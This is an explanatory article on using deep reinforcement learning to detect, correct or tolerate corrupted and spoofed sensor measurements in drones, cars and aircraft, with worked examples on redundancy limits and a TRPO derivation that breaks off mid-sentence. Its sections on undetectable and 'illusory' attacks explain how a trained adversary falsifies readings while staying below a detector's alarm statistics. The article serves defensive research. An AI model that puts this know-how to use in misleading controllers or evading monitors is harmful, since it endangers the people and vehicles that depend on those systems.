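# Deep reinforcement learning as a defence against corrupted sensor measurements in autonomous systems

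## How sensor errors reach the decisions of an autonomous system

An autonomous system, such as a drone, a driverless car or a mobile robot, chooses its actions from sensor readings, with no person checking each decision. A wrong reading can therefore make a sound controller do harm. For example, a drone whose altimeter reads too high will descend towards the ground. Engineers have traditionally guarded against such errors with duplicate sensors and with filters based on the machine's equations of motion. In deep reinforcement learning, a newer approach, a neural network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to recognise a false reading, to repair it or to keep control despite it. In many experiments, a second network learns at the same time how to falsify the readings most harmfully. Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous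 Systems under Cyber Attacks*, trained both networks with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much one update can change a network's behaviour.

### One reading, once round the loop

The *state* is the true physical condition of the system: for a hovering drone, its height, speed and tilt. Nothing on board has direct access to it. Sensors turn the state into a *measurement*, and an *observer* turns the measurement into an estimate of the state. A *policy*, the rule that picks what to do, maps the estimate to an *action*, here a motor command. The action and the wind together produce the next state, and the loop starts again, often many times a second. In symbols close to those of Gupta and Yang:

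$$y_t = g(x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_t = h(y_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{x}_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $y_t$ the measurement, $\hat{x}_t$ the estimate, $u_t$ the action and $w_t$ a random disturbance such as a gust. Corruption enters at $g$, and the error passes to everything to the right of it.

Suppose the drone is hovering at its target height of 100 metres when the altimeter starts to read 5 metres too high. If the observer has no other source of height data, it estimates 105 metres. The policy cuts thrust, and the drone sinks until the altimeter reads 100 metres and the true height is 95. The reading and the estimate now both match the target, so the onboard data no longer show a deviation. The measurement error has put the drone in the wrong place, and correcting the data later will not undo a collision on the way down.

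Real vehicles have many such loops, and an error in one can affect another. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of 71 papers on falsified sensor data in robotic vehicles, covers six groups of sensors that attackers can deceive: satellite navigation receivers, laser scanners (LiDAR), cameras, inertial units (which measure acceleration and rotation), microphones, and ultrasonic or radar rangefinders. The consequences depend on what the vehicle uses the reading for. A phantom obstacle in the laser data can make a car brake hard on a motorway. False inertial data can destabilise a drone, and can also trigger needless motion compensation in the camera, which blurs the image and causes the object detector to misclassify objects. By tracing paths from sensor to action, Xu and colleagues counted 103 possible attacks, of which earlier work had carried out only 26. They excluded robots in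 which one network turns sensor data straight into commands, because such designs were mostly academic, but much of the research on hardening learned controllers studies that design.

### Noise, faults and attacks

All sensors have *noise*, a small random scatter around the true value. It mostly averages out, and designers allow for it. A *fault* is a larger error with a physical cause, such as ice, wear or a broken wire. In an *attack*, somebody chooses the error to produce a particular effect. A *corrupted measurement* is one that a fault or an attack has changed beyond ordinary noise.

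Better accuracy reduces noise but does little about the other two. RNTF's *ESA study* (2026) summarises a European Space Agency study of positioning for automated driving that named availability, robustness and verification as priorities alongside accuracy.

A well-documented fault of this kind led to the crash of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, on 1 June 2009. All 228 people on board died. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air safety investigation authority, the accident began with errors in the measured airspeed. The aircraft computed its speed from the total pressure in a forward-facing tube, called a Pitot probe, and the static pressure of the surrounding air. Three Pitot probes fed three independent computers, and the flight controls used the median of the three speeds. If one speed strayed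 too far from the others, the system dropped it and averaged the remaining two. If those two also disagreed, the system rejected both and switched to a control mode with fewer automatic protections. It also switched to this mode if the speed used by the flight controls fell by more than 30 knots in one second.

Taking the median of three probe readings protects against one faulty probe, but not against a single cause that affects several probes at once, even if independent computers process the readings. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes. In a blocked probe, the total pressure falls towards the static pressure, so the computed speed drops sharply. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

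In this accident, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. For part of that time the displayed speeds were valid and agreed with one another. Gupta and Yang open their paper with the accident and attribute the stall to pilots acting on corrupted measurements, but BEA's official account lists control inputs that destabilised the flight path, the crew's failure to connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and their failure to recognise the stall.

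Rejecting bad data also caused harm. Deep in the stall, the recorded speeds became invalid again and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which is the way to recover from a stall, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. The aircraft's checks caught the bad airspeed almost at once, but the accident still happened because nobody flew the aircraft safely without reliable airspeed data.

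Deliberate corruption is most visible today in satellite navigation. *India's Preparedness for Mitigation of GNSS RFI* (Airports Authority of India, 2026), a paper for a meeting of the UN's civil aviation body, distinguishes two kinds of intentional interference. *Jamming* leaves the receiver without a signal, which at least shows that something is missing. *Spoofing* feeds it a false signal, so the aircraft relies on wrong navigational data.

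On 1 December 2025 India's aviation minister, K Rammohan Naidu, told the upper house of parliament that some flights had reported spoofing near Delhi's main airport while using GPS-based landing procedures. According to News On Air's *Civil Aviation Minister Informs Rajya Sabha of GPS Spoofing Near IGI Airport* (2025), affected flights approaching Runway 10 used contingency procedures. Operations at the other runway ends were unaffected because conventional navigational aids were available there. The article gives no information about who was responsible. Delhi was not an isolated case, as the Airports Authority of India counted 1,951 reports of satellite-navigation interference between November 2023 and November 2025, a total that does not separate spoofing from jamming. The authority lists drift off course, spurious ground-proximity warnings and loss of weather radar among the possible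 effects.

Those aircraft had pilots and a second way to navigate. Sensor interference is harder to establish in uncrewed cases, where a drone with a false position can look the same from the ground as one with a mistyped route. Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that two Ukrainian drones hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia on 7 May 2026, and that Ukraine's foreign minister said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. His statement comes from one side in the war, and no investigation has published sensor data to support it. Estonia's defence minister was more cautious about 39 incursions into Estonian airspace, for which the possible causes include human or technical errors in setting the routes as well as Russian action (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026).

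### Predicting a reading before it arrives

Spotting a false reading requires something to compare it with. The *Kalman filter*, the textbook observer since the 1960s, supplies a prediction. In each cycle the filter takes its last estimate and the last action and computes, from the equations of motion, where the system should be now. It then compares the new measurement with the one this prediction implies, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

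$$\hat{x}_t = \bar{x}_t + K_t\,(y_t - C\bar{x}_t)$$

The predicted state is $\bar{x}_t$, and the matrix $C$ converts a state into the measurement it should produce. The term in brackets is the *residual*, the difference between the sensor's measurement and the predicted one. The gain $K_t$ sets how strongly the residual corrects the prediction, and it is small when the prediction is much more reliable than the sensor.

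Suppose a drone has one altimeter, its predicted altitude is 100 metres with a variance of 1 square metre, and the altimeter's noise has a variance of 3 square metres. The gain is then $1/(1+3) = 0.25$. If the altimeter reads 103 metres, the residual is 3 metres and the new estimate is $100 + 0.25 \times 3 = 100.75$ metres.

The same numbers give a test for corruption. With healthy sensors the residual should have a variance of $1 + 3 = 4$, hence a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a common rule raises an alarm beyond three standard deviations, here 6 metres. For several sensors at once, the rule compares $r_t^\top S_t^{-1} r_t$ with a threshold, where $r_t$ is the vector of residuals and $S_t$ the covariance that the model predicts for it. (The A330's 30-knot rule was a crude relative of this test, with the speed one second earlier as the prediction.)

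Gaussian noise alone exceeds a threshold of three standard deviations about 0.27% of the time, which at 50 readings a second means a false alarm roughly every seven seconds. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger attacks pass undetected. Even with the threshold at 6 metres, an attack that produces a residual of 5 metres passes the test and shifts the estimate by 1.25 metres in a single update.

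The filter and the test both depend on a model of the system, consisting of the equations of motion, the matrix $C$ and the noise variances. If the drone picks up a parcel and the equations still describe an empty drone, the residuals grow even though the sensors work correctly. Gupta and Yang give this dependence as their reason for learning a defence from data. They argue that an accurate model of a humanoid robot or an autonomous car may be difficult to derive from physical principles. They also cite earlier work in which neural networks handled sensor failures better than Kalman filters when the filter's model did not match the system.

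Learning doesn't need explicit equations, but this argument overlooks that it needs many trial runs. Gupta and Yang took theirs from a simulator, which is itself a model. If the simulator models the machine inaccurately, the learned defence will be wrong in the same places. Learning from a simulator therefore still depends on a model, although the model doesn't have to be written in a form that a filter can use.

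### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Reinforcement learning starts from a description of repeated choice, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a *reward*, a number that scores each step. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

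$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The learner tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, without being given the transition probabilities. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

Two averages guide the adjustment. As Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define them, the state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, and the action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from then on. Their difference is the *advantage*:

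$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, so training should make it more likely.

Take a drone that is either level or tilted, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A level drone earns a reward of 1 per step, and under the current policy it waits and stays level, so $V(\text{level}) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A tilted drone earns nothing on that step and has two options:

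| Action when tilted | What follows | $Q$ | Probability under the policy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Level at the next step | $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ | 0.8 | $+0.9$ |
| Wait | Level or crashed, with equal chance | $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ | 0.2 | $-3.6$ |

The value of the tilted state is $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 4.5 = 8.1$, and subtracting it from each $Q$ gives the advantages. Training will therefore shift probability from waiting to correcting.

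If the drone is tilted but a single false sensor reading says "level", the policy waits, as it always does when the reading is level. The expected return drops from 8.1 to 4.5, even though the policy hasn't changed. This loss of 3.6 is the negative of the advantage of waiting in the tilted state. A single false reading lowers the expected return by however much worse the resulting action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the *true* state, so the same error can be harmless at one moment and ruinous at the next.

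The standard model of imperfect sensing is the *partially observable* Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each one given the true state and the action that led there. The decision-maker does best to keep updating a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. A Kalman filter's estimate and its variance together form such a belief. Because the observation probabilities are fixed in advance, they can describe a sensor that fails one time in a hundred but not an opponent who waits until the drone is tilted.

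Researchers give the adversary its own policy, whose actions are errors in the measurement. In Gupta and Yang's experiment, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and earns $0.08 - |\sin\theta|$ at each step, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from the vertical. The adversary earns the negative of that reward.

### What a threat model has to state

Calling a system "robust to attack" is meaningful only if the attack is specified. A *threat model* must specify at least which sensors the attacker can alter, how large an error it may add (the *perturbation budget*), what it knows, and how long the attack lasts.

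In Gupta and Yang's experiments, the measurement has five components, and the adversary alters one of them, $\sin\theta$. In the basic setting, the adversary's budget lets it shift this component by up to two standard deviations of its normal variation in either direction. This is about 0.9 degrees of tilt, while an episode ends when the pole passes roughly 11.5 degrees. Gupta and Yang also tried budgets twice and four times as large. The adversary receives the true state and may add an error at every one of up to 1,000 steps.

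The Air France fault, by comparison, affected several airspeed readings, and no adversary chose the error. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell by more than three quarters, and the first episode lasted about half a minute on that display. A sudden, very large error like this is easy to notice but hard to fly through, whereas a small, persistent error chosen by a well-informed adversary is hard to notice. Success against one kind of error is therefore weak evidence of success against the other.

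Threat models are often most pessimistic about what the attacker knows. An adversary that receives the true state has better information than the controller it attacks, and some experiments also give it the policy's weights. Xu and colleagues assume a more ordinary attacker, who has no access to the vehicle's settings or software and can only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensors. Assuming a well-informed attacker is reasonable in a test, since a defence that survives one should also survive a poorly informed attacker with the same budget. However, this assumption does not compensate for testing with too small a budget.

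Wu and colleagues distinguish *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with a network's training data, from attacks on a trained network in use. The defences against sensor corruption deal with the second kind, in which the weights are fixed and only the incoming measurements are false. Many of these defences do train the network on falsified readings, but the defender creates those readings to prepare it for an attack.

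### Three places to defend the loop

A defence can *correct the reading* by estimating the true state in the observer before the policy acts. Recovering the true state is possible only if the remaining measurements contain enough information. The A330's median vote was one such defence, and it depended on two of the three probes being good.

A defence can *raise an alarm*. A detector runs beside the control loop and checks whether the measurements can be trusted, as the residual test does. How much an alarm helps depends on the response, which was a contingency procedure at Delhi but was left to a startled crew on Flight 447.

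Alternatively, the system can act well despite a wrong reading. The defender trains the policy on corrupted readings so that its actions stay tolerable even when nobody has corrected or noticed the error. Such a policy might make a small correction even when the sensor reads "level", giving up some reward when the reading is right to lose less when it is wrong.

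## When a corrupted measurement can be detected or corrected at all

A defence can recognise a false reading only if other data contradict it. Those data come from *redundancy*, which means that the system has more measurements than state variables. If two altimeters measure the same height, their uncorrupted readings are equal apart from noise, so they lie close to a line when plotted against each other. Similarly, uncorrupted readings from five sensors on a system with four state variables lie close to a four-dimensional surface in a five-dimensional space. A set of readings well off the surface must include a false one, but false readings that stay on the surface cannot be distinguished from correct readings of a different state.

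*Detecting* an error means establishing that some reading is false, *identifying* it means finding the sensor responsible, and *correcting* it means recovering the true value. A drone whose two altimeters read 100 and 105 metres can detect an error but can't identify which altimeter is wrong. If a third altimeter reads 100 metres and at most one of the three is false, then the 105-metre reading is false and the true height is 100 metres. If two are false and agree, a majority vote gives the wrong height, although the disagreement with the third still shows that something is wrong. If all three are false and agree, comparing the readings can't detect the error.

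### A pendulum that leans slightly

Gupta and Yang illustrate redundancy with a pole at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, for which the sensors measure both $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Uncorrupted pairs of readings lie on the unit circle, because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$. The observer projects a corrupted pair back onto the circle, and Gupta and Yang argue that it is easy to get an estimate close to the true state if the perturbation is slight.

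They don't put numbers to this example. The calculation here is an independent one, not a result from their paper, but it uses the largest error that their adversary could add to the sine in the basic setting, about 0.0158. Suppose the pole leans by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees:

| | Cosine | Sine | Angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.99995 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| After the attack on the sine | 0.99995 | 0.0258 | none fits exactly |
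| Nearest point on the circle | 0.99967 | 0.0258 | 0.0258 |

The attacked pair is only about 0.0003 off the circle. Projection gives an angle of 0.0258, so almost all of the error remains. Near the upright position, the circle runs nearly parallel to the sine axis, so a false sine moves the pair mostly along it. The estimate is close to the true angle only because the attack was small, and the error is still larger than the lean itself. If the attacker subtracts 0.0158 instead of adding it, the pole appears to lean the other way.

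Suppose the observer knows that only the sine is suspect. It can discard the sine and use the cosine, which gives the size of the angle, 0.01, but not its sign, because a pole leaning left has the same cosine as one leaning right by the same amount. The controller needs the sign to push the cart in the correct direction. Identifying the bad sensor is therefore not always enough to correct the value.

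Even finding the size of the lean requires an almost perfect cosine reading. An error of 0.001 changes the cosine of an upright pole from 1 to 0.999, which makes the pole appear to lean by about 0.045 radians. That is nearly three times the error the attacker added to the sine, so a cosine sensor with this error is useless for measuring a lean of 0.01 radians. An attacker who controls both readings needs to change the cosine by only 0.0003 to put the false pair exactly on the unit circle, and then no test on the pair can detect the attack.

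### How many false sensors a linear system can tolerate

The pendulum calculation uses readings from a single instant. Over several steps, the equations of motion also tie each reading to the ones before it, which adds redundancy. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly how much false data a linear system can then tolerate. They write the system as

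$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the error that the attacker adds. (Known control inputs don't affect the result.) The attacker chooses up to $q$ of the $p$ sensors, keeps the same ones throughout, and may add errors of any size to them. An observer can always recover the state from $T$ steps of data if and only if

$$\left|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz)\cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\right| > 2q \quad \text{for every } z \neq 0$$

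Here $z$ is the difference between two possible starting states, $CA^tz$ is the resulting difference in the uncorrupted readings at step $t$, and "supp" is the set of sensors where that difference is not zero. The condition means that any two different starting states must produce different uncorrupted readings on more than $2q$ sensors.

The two altimeters show why the condition has $2q$ rather than $q$. The correct readings for heights of 100 and 105 metres differ on two sensors, which is not more than $2q$ when $q = 1$. If the altimeters read 100 and 105, the height could be 100 with the second altimeter false, or 105 with the first false. If the correct readings differed on three sensors, at least two sensors would match the true height. The other height would require both of those to be false, so only the true height would fit the data with at most one false sensor.

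A difference can show up on at most $p$ sensors, so $2q$ must be smaller than $p$, and an observer can never guarantee recovery once half the sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems can tolerate the maximum number of false sensors this allows, for example one out of three or four, or two out of five or six. Two recent reviews, *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) and *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), still present these conditions as fundamental limits.

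"Almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, but the matrices that describe real machines aren't arbitrary. The total number of sensors matters less than how many of them give information about each state variable. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) simulates a vehicle on a plane with eight sensors, two for position and two for speed along each axis. By the general count it should tolerate three false sensors, but it can't correct even one. The speed sensors give no information about where the vehicle started, because it moves in the same way everywhere. Each position coordinate therefore depends on two sensors, and if they disagree, there is no other way to tell which is right.

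Detecting an attack requires less redundancy than correcting for it. A system is *observable* if the history of its readings determines its state. Tan and colleagues explain that detecting any attack on $q$ sensors requires the system to stay observable after the loss of any $q$ sensors, while recovering the state uniquely requires it to stay observable after the loss of any $2q$. In *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the same two levels of redundancy to build a detector and an estimator for a class of nonlinear systems, so the doubling is not limited to linear systems.

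These results come with assumptions that real machines only partly meet. Fawzi and colleagues assume no sensor noise and exact knowledge of $A$ and $C$. With noise, small attacks can hide in it. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, bound the damage for noise of at most $v_{\max}$ per sensor. If their residual test raises no alarm, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\frac{(\sqrt{p}+1)\sqrt{p-q}}{\rho}\; v_{\max}$$

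where $\rho$ measures how strongly a change in the state shows up in the least informative set of $p-q$ sensors. For the pendulum, that set is the cosine alone, which changes by only about 0.01 for each radian of lean at an angle of 0.01. To first order, the bound then allows an error of about 240 times the noise. Noise of one part in ten thousand could hide an error of up to 0.024 radians, more than twice the true lean. A system can therefore satisfy the condition for detection and still be badly protected in practice.

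The best possible observer looks for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data. This search is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves all large cases quickly, but a small vehicle can try every combination. If three of its eight sensors are false, it has 56 sets of five to check.

### Attacks that leave no trace

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) defines an attack as undetectable if the measurements are the same as they would be in normal operation from some starting state. For example, if both sensors for one position coordinate of the vehicle with eight sensors are wrong by the same constant amount from the start, the data match those of a vehicle that began somewhere else. The paper also gives another version of the doubling, in which an attack on $k$ components that no monitor can identify exists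 exactly when an undetectable attack on at most $2k$ components exists.

In a random environment, two runs are never quite alike, so a defender can't simply compare the data with what normal operation would have produced. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore compare probability distributions. Their measure is the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log \frac{P}{Q}\right]$$

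which is zero only if the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Here $P$ describes the whole sequence of observations and actions that a policy experiences without an attack, and $Q$ the sequence under attack. An *illusory attack* does as much harm as it can while keeping the divergence below a set limit. If the divergence is zero, any detector sounds the alarm exactly as often with the attack as without it.

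The smallest example has one decision. The system starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the policy picks an action to suit the state it observes. An adversary that always reports the wrong state cuts the expected return from 1 to 0, but A now appears in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, which reveals the attack. The adversary can avoid this by always reporting B when the true state is A, but reporting A only half the time when the true state is B. A then appears in one third of episodes, as it would without an attack. The policy is still misled two thirds of the time and its expected return is 1/6, so the adversary does most of the damage while staying hidden.

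Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained such attacks with reinforcement learning on four standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. They gave the victim a detector trained on normal runs and set to a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also recognised the earlier attacks, but they found illusory attacks suspicious about as often as normal operation. Ten people are too few to establish that humans can't see the difference. The researchers also matched the limit on the divergence to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so a better detector might catch more illusory attacks.

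The result for zero divergence holds for every detector, but it concerns a powerful attacker. The adversary in these experiments knew how the environment behaves and could alter the whole observation, within a limit on the size of the change, so there was no protected sensor to check the altered readings against.

### Why learning doesn't remove the limits

A detector or observer, including a trained neural network, is a rule that turns data into an answer. If two situations produce the same data, the rule gives the same answer in both, so when the right answers differ, it is wrong in at least one. A rule that uses randomness gives each answer with the same probability in both situations. A neural network with enough training might find traces that these theories miss if the data contain them, but neither more training nor a larger network can distinguish situations that produce the same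 data.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) concludes that more training can't make up for too little redundancy when learned detectors are used in mobile networks, where phones supply many of the measurements. Without enough redundancy, a harmful case and a harmless one can give identical data, which no amount of training can separate. Noise doesn't help either, because adding the same noise to identical data leaves the two cases just as hard to tell apart. Earlier researchers had trained a neural network to detect falsified network data and reported detection rates of 62% to 99%, depending on how far the attacker had amplified the values. Al-Eryani doesn't dispute those figures, which come from cases where the false data differ from honest data.

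Learning can still be useful within these limits. A network may discover a relation between sensors that no engineer wrote down, and use redundancy that was already in the data. It can also learn which of two indistinguishable states is more common. If the pole leaned left in 90% of the training cases, an observer with only the cosine of the pole's angle should guess left, and it will usually be right as long as conditions resemble those in training. But an attacker who knows the observer guesses this way can wait until the pole leans right.

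*A Secure Control Learning Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence based on reinforcement learning that depends on redundant sensors to recover the state. It explicitly assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors and that the system stays observable after any $2s$ of them are removed, where $s$ is the largest number of sensors under attack. A bank of conventional observers, each using a different subset of sensors, finds a consistent subset and estimates the state from it. Reinforcement learning then finds a control policy that limits the damage.

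### What new information changes

A defender can make two indistinguishable cases distinguishable by obtaining different data, most directly by adding a sensor that the attacker can't reach. With a single sensor, an attacker can alter the data without changing the mean or variance of the residuals, so a standard residual test raises alarms no more often than before. Gupta, Sikdar and Chattopadhyay (2020), in *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack*, show that the same kind of attack does change the statistics when a few sensors are known to be safe. The false data pull the estimate away from the truth, so the safe sensors' readings differ from the predictions based on that estimate.

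Protected sensors can even raise the tolerable share of false sensors above one half, the limit when any sensor might be false. In Al-Eryani's model of six neighbouring radio cells, three protected counters raise the number of false channels the monitor can tolerate from two to six, which is all of the unprotected ones. Those three counters determine the state on their own, so safety no longer depends on the other channels. With two protected counters, placing them in adjacent cells worked better than placing them far apart, though Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this.

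Past readings can help detect corruption because the state has to obey the equations of motion. Another independent calculation illustrates this with a light rod one metre long, with a weight on top, standing on a cart that is held still. At a lean of 0.01 radians, gravity increases the rod's angular velocity by about 0.10 radians per second every second, and at 0.0258 radians by about 0.25. After a tenth of a second, the two cases differ by about 0.015 radians per second in angular velocity. If the angular velocity sensor is uncorrupted and accurate enough, a short history of readings can therefore reveal a false sine that a single pair of readings can't. Gupta and Yang's observer handles each measurement separately, so it can't use this history.

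Fawzi and colleagues proved that, without noise, measuring for more than $n$ steps doesn't increase the number of corrupted sensors that can be corrected, where $n$ is the number of state variables. More steps can average out noise, but they can't reveal a variable that never affects the uncorrupted sensors.

The defender can also detect some attacks by adding a small random signal to the motor commands. In a *replay attack*, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back later, so the signal's effect is missing from the replayed readings. But Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that in a linear system, such a signal doesn't expose any attack that was undetectable without it. An undetectable attack produces the same readings as some attack-free run of the system. The signal changes the readings equally in both runs, so they still match, even if the attacker knows nothing about the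 signal.

That proof relies on linearity. In a nonlinear system, as Kim and colleagues note, the control input can determine whether the state is observable at all. With the pendulum, for example, the cosine is about 20 times as sensitive to the angle at a lean of 0.2 radians as at 0.01. Tilting the pole that far on purpose would therefore make the cosine a much better check on the sine, but it would also bring the pole to the point where an episode ends in Gupta and Yang's experiment.

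### Staying safe when several states fit the data

A controller can sometimes keep a vehicle safe without knowing its true state. In a test by Tan and colleagues, an attacker falsified three of the vehicle's eight sensors. The observer found four starting states that fitted the data but could not identify the real one. At each step, the controller considered only commands that would keep the vehicle within its permitted range of positions and speeds whichever starting state was real, and chose the one closest to the intended command. The vehicle stayed within that range throughout. This approach would fail if the possible states were so far apart that no single command was safe for all of them.

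The safety rule also affects how much redundancy is needed. With one false sensor, the vehicle can't reliably determine its position, but it can still determine its speed, so it can keep to a speed limit under every such attack. Al-Eryani found the same effect in the radio network. A monitor that had to determine the load on every cell could tolerate one false channel. One that only had to protect a single cell could tolerate two, and one that needed only the total load could tolerate three. Some other rules, such as protecting three cells, did not increase the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate.

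Al-Eryani measured the trade-off between preventing overload and keeping a learned controller in use by simulating an attack on a monitor that can switch from that controller to a simple, verified one. Overload began at a load of 1. When the monitor trusted the state that the attacker preferred, it never switched, and the load reached 52.9. A monitor that switched as soon as the data were ambiguous did so at step 5 and kept the load below 0.23. A monitor that switched only when one of the possible states came near the danger zone waited until step 13, and the load peaked at 0.58. This last design never misses a real danger as long as the true state is among those it considers. But an attacker who can push the system towards the danger zone can still force the switch at will, which takes the learned controller out of service.

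## Trust region policy optimisation, step by step

A neural network can use redundant measurements only if training finds suitable weights. In trial-and-error training, a single bad adjustment can undo most of what the network has learned. TRPO limits each adjustment to make this less likely.

### Why plain policy gradients are fragile

A *policy gradient* method runs the current policy for a while, records what happened, and computes which small change to the weights would raise the return fastest:

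$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights and $A$ for the advantage. Moving the weights along $g$ makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The method takes a step in that direction, discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

The gradient gives a direction but not a safe distance. A network that learns to classify photographs can recover from an oversized step fairly easily, because the photographs stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data. If an oversized step makes a drone crash on take-off, the next batch of data consists of crashes and contains almost nothing about hovering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the practical weakness of policy gradients as a collapse in performance after one large step, followed by slow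 recovery.

Taking many gradient steps on each batch of data, with no limit on the total change to the policy, can severely damage it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained policies this way on seven simulated robot tasks in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The average score was −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. On one task, a running robot called the half cheetah, training left the policy far worse than random.

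Keeping weight changes small doesn't reliably prevent this, because equal changes can have very different effects on behaviour. Suppose a policy's thrust commands scatter around their mean by 1 newton. Shifting the mean by 0.1 newtons hardly changes what the drone does. If the commands scatter by only 0.01 newtons, the same shift leaves almost no overlap between the old and new commands. TRPO therefore uses the KL divergence to measure a step by how much it changes the action probabilities.

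### Predicting the return of a policy that has not yet run

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an identity that Kakade and Langford had used in 2002. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The new policy's expected return equals the old policy's plus the expected sum of discounted advantages along the new policy's runs, with each advantage calculated using the old policy's value function $V$. An advantage is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, so when these terms are discounted and summed over a run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total discounted reward minus the value of the starting state.

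We can check the identity on the tilted drone from the table of advantages. The drone's current policy corrects with probability 0.8, which gives an expected return of 8.1, and the advantages are +0.9 for correcting and −3.6 for waiting. If a new policy corrects with probability 0.9, the identity gives $8.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.1 \times 3.6 = 8.55$, which matches a direct calculation.

The identity requires an average over the states that the *new* policy will visit, and nobody knows those before running it. Schulman and colleagues replace them with the states that the old policy visited, which are already in the data. The result is the *surrogate objective*:

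$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The fraction, called the *probability ratio*, corrects for the change in the choice of actions, so an action that the new policy picks twice as often as the old one gets twice the weight. The change in which states the policy visits remains uncorrected.

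An invented example shows the consequence. A drone lands in two stages and can descend slowly or fast in each. One fast stage saves time and gives a return of 1, but two fast stages end in a crash and a return of −10. The old policy always descends slowly. Under that policy, going fast in either stage has an advantage of +1, so if a new policy goes fast with probability $p$ in each stage, the surrogate predicts a return of $2p$. The true expected return, without discounting, is $2p - 12p^2$.

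| Probability of a fast stage | Surrogate's prediction | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | −10 |

The prediction is accurate when the policy changes a little but badly wrong when it changes a lot. It fails because the old policy never reached the second stage after a fast first stage, so its data don't include that dangerous state. The error grows with $p^2$ because a crash requires two departures from the old policy.

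### The lower bound

Schulman and colleagues' proof rests on the same observation. If two policies disagree with probability at most $\alpha$ at any step, the surrogate accounts for the first disagreement in a run but not for what follows from it, so its error is of order $\alpha^2$. Expressed with the KL divergence, the result is

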